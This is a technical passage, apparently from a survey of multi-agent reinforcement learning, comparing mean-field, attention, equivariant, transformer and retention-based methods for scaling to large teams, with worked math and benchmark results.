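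Mean-field methods keep every neighbor but record only how common each action is among them. The idea comes from physics, where the average effect of many particles can stand in for the particles themselves. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive the method in two steps. They first assume that agent j's action-value function is an average over pairs, each consisting of the agent and one of its N neighbors:

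Qⱼ(s, **a**) = (1/N) Σₖ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ).

They then write each neighbor's action as a list with a single 1, and define the mean action ā as the average of these lists. If two of a robot's four neighbors move forward, one stays and one turns left, ā is 0.5 for "forward", 0.25 for "stay", 0.25 for "left" and 0 for the rest. Each neighbor's action is the mean plus a deviation, aₖ = ā + δₖ, so a Taylor expansion gives

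Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, ā) + ∇Qⱼ · δₖ + a second-order term in δₖ.

The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term disappears when the algorithm averages over the neighbors. Yang and colleagues show that the second-order terms are bounded if Qⱼ is smooth, and argue that they tend to cancel if the neighbors are similar. Dropping them leaves

Qⱼ(s, **a**) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, ā).

If each agent has m actions, the action part of the input is 2m numbers, regardless of team size. For 1,000 agents with ten actions each, that is 20 numbers instead of 10,000.

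With separate actions like the warehouse robot's, the second step can be exact. The pairwise function has one value for each action a neighbor might take. Averaging over the four neighbors gives half the value for "forward" plus a quarter each of the values for "stay" and "left", which depends only on ā. The demanding assumption is therefore the first one, that the same pairwise function applies to every neighbor. Under that assumption, it doesn't matter which neighbor moves forward, but at a crossing the robot ahead clears the way by moving forward, while the robot at the side causes a collision. With continuous actions, the average also loses information, because two neighbors steering hard left and hard right have the same average as two going straight.

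Several later papers try to relax these assumptions. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the method to populations with several types of agent. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that the mean action leaves out how the other agents' states are distributed. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) argues that agents with a limited view should give more weight to the neighbors that matter most.

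### What a mean-field agent has to know when it acts

In mean-field Q-learning, an agent's policy depends on the state and on ā, the average of its neighbors' actions. This is circular, because the neighbors' actions also depend on the agent's own. The usual solution is to use the average from the previous step, but *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) points out that this can make agents react late. Each agent must also find out what its neighbors have just done, so execution is not decentralized in the way it is for IPPO or QMIX.

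An agent may not need to observe everyone. If half of a large population moves forward, a random sample of 100 agents estimates that share with a standard error of five percentage points, whether the population has ten thousand members or a million. The graph-attention paper describes an earlier method for agents that cannot see the whole population. It updates the average action using samples from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions, and it performed better than the original mean-field algorithm. But sampling doesn't help if one particular agent matters, since a random sample will usually miss it.

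### A thousand agents and one number

The largest of Yang and colleagues' tests is a one-step game called Gaussian Squeeze. Each of N agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward depends only on the sum x:

G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)²/200²).

With 100 agents, all the methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000, both mean-field methods (one based on Q-learning, the other actor-critic) learned to coordinate, while three kinds of independent learner and a variant of MADDPG learned nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that averaging protects the critic from the noise of so many exploring teammates.

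The game suits the method unusually well because the reward depends only on an agent's own number and the average of the others' numbers. The mean-field critic therefore loses nothing.

The three team sizes also differ in how much reward random choices earn. The reward is highest at a sum of about 445. A hundred agents that choose at random have an average sum of 450 and earn about 98% of the maximum, so success at that size proves little. Five hundred random agents have an average sum of 2,250, where the formula gives a reward of less than 10⁻³⁰. Learners that start from random choices would have almost no reward to learn from. The other methods may have failed as much because of how they explored as because of the information their critics received.

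In a broader test, two armies of 64 agents each fought 2,000 rounds of a grid battle game after training by self-play. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, but independent Q-learning beat the mean-field actor-critic method by a wide margin, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the mean action. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. Yang and colleagues left MADDPG out of this test because its critic has a fixed number of inputs and cannot handle agents that die.

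### Learning which teammates matter

A mean gives every neighbor the same weight, while attention learns the weights. The network computes a score for each teammate from that teammate's features and the agent's own. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the network uses to compute a weighted sum of the teammates' features. The number of parameters does not depend on the size of the team, but if every agent attends to every other, the number of scores grows with the square of the team size.

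The best-known critic of this kind is MAAC (multi-agent actor-attention-critic). Jensen and Goppelsroeder describe it as MADDPG combined with soft actor-critic, a single-agent method with stochastic policies. Its critics learn jointly through attention. MAAC samples all agents' actions from their policies, not just the learning agent's, much as FACMAC does. Like MADDPG, it needs every agent's observations and actions only during training. (Yang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their MADDPG variant without attention.)

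Attention can fail when the one important teammate is hard to single out. Suppose that teammate's attention score is 2 and everyone else's is 0. It receives 79% of the weight among three teammates but only 7% among 100, because the 99 small contributions add up. To restore the 79%, the network has to learn a score of about 5.9, which it can do only if the training data show clearly who matters.

### Networks that ignore the order of the agents

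Twenty-seven identical marines can appear in a critic's input in 27! orders, or about 10²⁸. Every order represents the same battle, but an ordinary network has to learn this from examples. A permutation-invariant network gives the same output for every order by design. Averages and attention-weighted sums have this property if the network treats all agents alike. A network that outputs one action per agent instead needs permutation equivariance, where swapping two agents' inputs swaps their outputs.

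Xu and colleagues built an equivariant network, but for the policy and not for the critic. In each layer, the output for agent i is

v(xᵢ) + tanh(u(average of all x)),

where xᵢ is agent i's input to the layer, and v and u are small networks that all agents share. The first term processes the agent's own information, and the second adds a summary of the team. Computation grows linearly with the number of agents, and the policy has at most twice as many parameters as an ordinary shared one. On 27m_vs_30m it has 69,600 parameters instead of 47,330.

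This design gives up decentralized execution. The shared policy must receive every agent's observations at every step, which amounts to 7,695 numbers on 27m_vs_30m. Xu and colleagues defend the choice with a warehouse example. A robot that cannot see its teammate may head for a shelf that the teammate is about to collect, and centralized training cannot supply the missing information.

They added the policy to QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO and a simpler actor-critic method, and kept each method's critic or mixing network. In a hard version of the robot warehouse with four robots, the best QPLEX policy earned 23.2 without the change and 44.6 with it. On 27m_vs_30m, QMIX and QPLEX won every battle with or without the new policy, but learned faster with it. The gains therefore show the value of information when agents act, and are little evidence of how much a critic needs to see.

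With equivariance, as with a shared network without agent IDs, two agents with identical inputs cannot take on different roles. Averaging also loses the information about which teammate did what, as in mean-field methods.

### Treating the team as a sequence

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which processes agents the way a language model processes words. *SrSv* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MAT as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes all the observations, combines information across them through attention, and outputs a value for each agent. The decoder is an autoregressive policy that then chooses the actions in sequence.

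The method relies on a way of splitting up the joint advantage, the amount by which a joint action beats the team's current expectation:

A(**a**) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₂ | a₁) + … + Aₙ(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

In the Climb Game, suppose both agents are stuck at (B, B), which earns 7. Switching to (A, A) has a joint advantage of 11 − 7 = 4. If agent 1 switches first, its share of that advantage is −30 − 7 = −37, and agent 2's share is 11 − (−30) = 41. In a sequence model, agent 2 knows when agent 1 has played A, so it can learn to answer A with A without changing how it answers B. After that, A is worth 11 to agent 1 and B only 7, so agent 1 has a reason to switch.

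*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the order of the agents now matters, because early agents influence later ones. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) proposes a version that does not depend on the order.

MAT also uses the joint advantage to update every agent's policy, which Wan and colleagues consider inefficient. Their method, SrSv, estimates a separate value for each agent, given the actions of the agents before it. On the StarCraft map 3s5z, SrSv took 1.12 million steps to reach a 50% win rate, compared with 1.30 million for MAPPO and 2.00 million for MAT.

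### Memory with a thousand agents

Attention between all pairs of agents takes a lot of memory when there are many agents. With 1,024 agents, one set of attention weights has about a million entries, or 4 megabytes. A training batch of 10,000 steps would need 42 gigabytes for each set, and a transformer has several.

*Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces attention with retention, which carries a fixed-size summary from one agent to the next instead of comparing every pair of agents, so memory grows linearly with the number of agents. The summary also carries information from earlier time steps. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) also achieves linear memory growth, using Mamba, another replacement for attention, and matches MAT's performance.

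To test Sable with very large teams, Mahjoub and colleagues created a task called Neom, in which the agents must form a repeating pattern together. Each agent observes whether it is in the right position and what it did before, and all share one reward. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the largest available graphics card. Sable used about as much memory as IPPO and ended with 40% to 50% of the agents in the right position. IPPO learned quickly at first, but its results got worse as training continued.

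IPPO's decline may be due to poorly tuned settings. Training was too slow to search for new ones, so Mahjoub and colleagues reused those that had worked best with 16 agents. They did this for all three methods, but settings that suit one method at a larger scale may not suit another. Where MAT did fit in memory, Sable's lead over it was small, so MAT was limited in this task more by memory than by learning.

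Sable did best in 34 of the 45 standard tasks. In Connector, where agents have to link pairs of points on a grid without blocking each other, it scored 0.85 with three agents, and the next-best method scored 0.83. With 23 agents on a larger grid, Sable scored 0.69 and the next-best method 0.26. In the SMACv2 scenario with 20 units, Sable scored 1.11, below the best method's 1.32.

### Training small and acting large

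A network that accepts any number of agents can also train with a few and then control many, which avoids the memory problem during training. Wan and colleagues trained teams of eight simulated cars to reach their targets without colliding, then tested the same policies with more cars. The table lists the share of cars that reached their targets using policies trained for the longer of two periods.

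| Cars in the test | MAPPO | MAT | SrSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 93% | 93% |
| 64 | 7% | 86% | 91% |
| 256 | 7% | 87% | 92% |
| 512 | 2% | 68% | 81% |

MAPPO had learned the task poorly even with eight cars, so scale alone doesn't explain its low numbers. Policies trained for a shorter time with 16 cars did much worse with 1,024 cars, where 30% of cars arrived with SrSv, 16% with MAT and 4% with MAPPO. Training with 32 cars almost removed SrSv's lead over MAT with 1,024 cars, where 22% arrived with SrSv and 21% with MAT.

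MAT and SrSv had information that MAPPO's cars lacked, because their policies receive every car's observation and the actions of the cars earlier in the sequence. Sable also passes this information along, but as a fixed-size summary. *Oryx* (2025), which adapts Sable to learning from recorded data, notes that its computation when acting grows only linearly with the number of agents. But each agent still has to wait for those before it, and at a millisecond per choice, the last of 1,024 would wait about a second.

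In the table, o and m are the sizes of one agent's observation and action, s is the size of the state, and g is the number of agents in a local group.

| Method | Input to the critic | Main assumption | Needed when acting | Largest team tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG-K | (k + 1)(o + m) per agent | Only the nearest agents matter | Own observation | 9 for reward |
| Local-critic PPO | g × o per agent | Only trains on adjoining track matter | Own observation | 30 |
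| Mean-field Q-learning | s + 2m per agent | Neighbors are interchangeable | State or observation, and neighbors' average last action | 1,000 |
| Equivariant policy | Same as the method it extends | An average describes the team well enough | Everyone's observations | 27 |
| MAT | n × o, with n² comparisons | Agents can choose in sequence | Everyone's observations and the earlier agents' actions | 512 in training, 1,024 after transfer |
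| Sable | n × o, with linear memory | As for MAT, and a fixed-size summary is enough | As for MAT, in summarized form | 1,024 |
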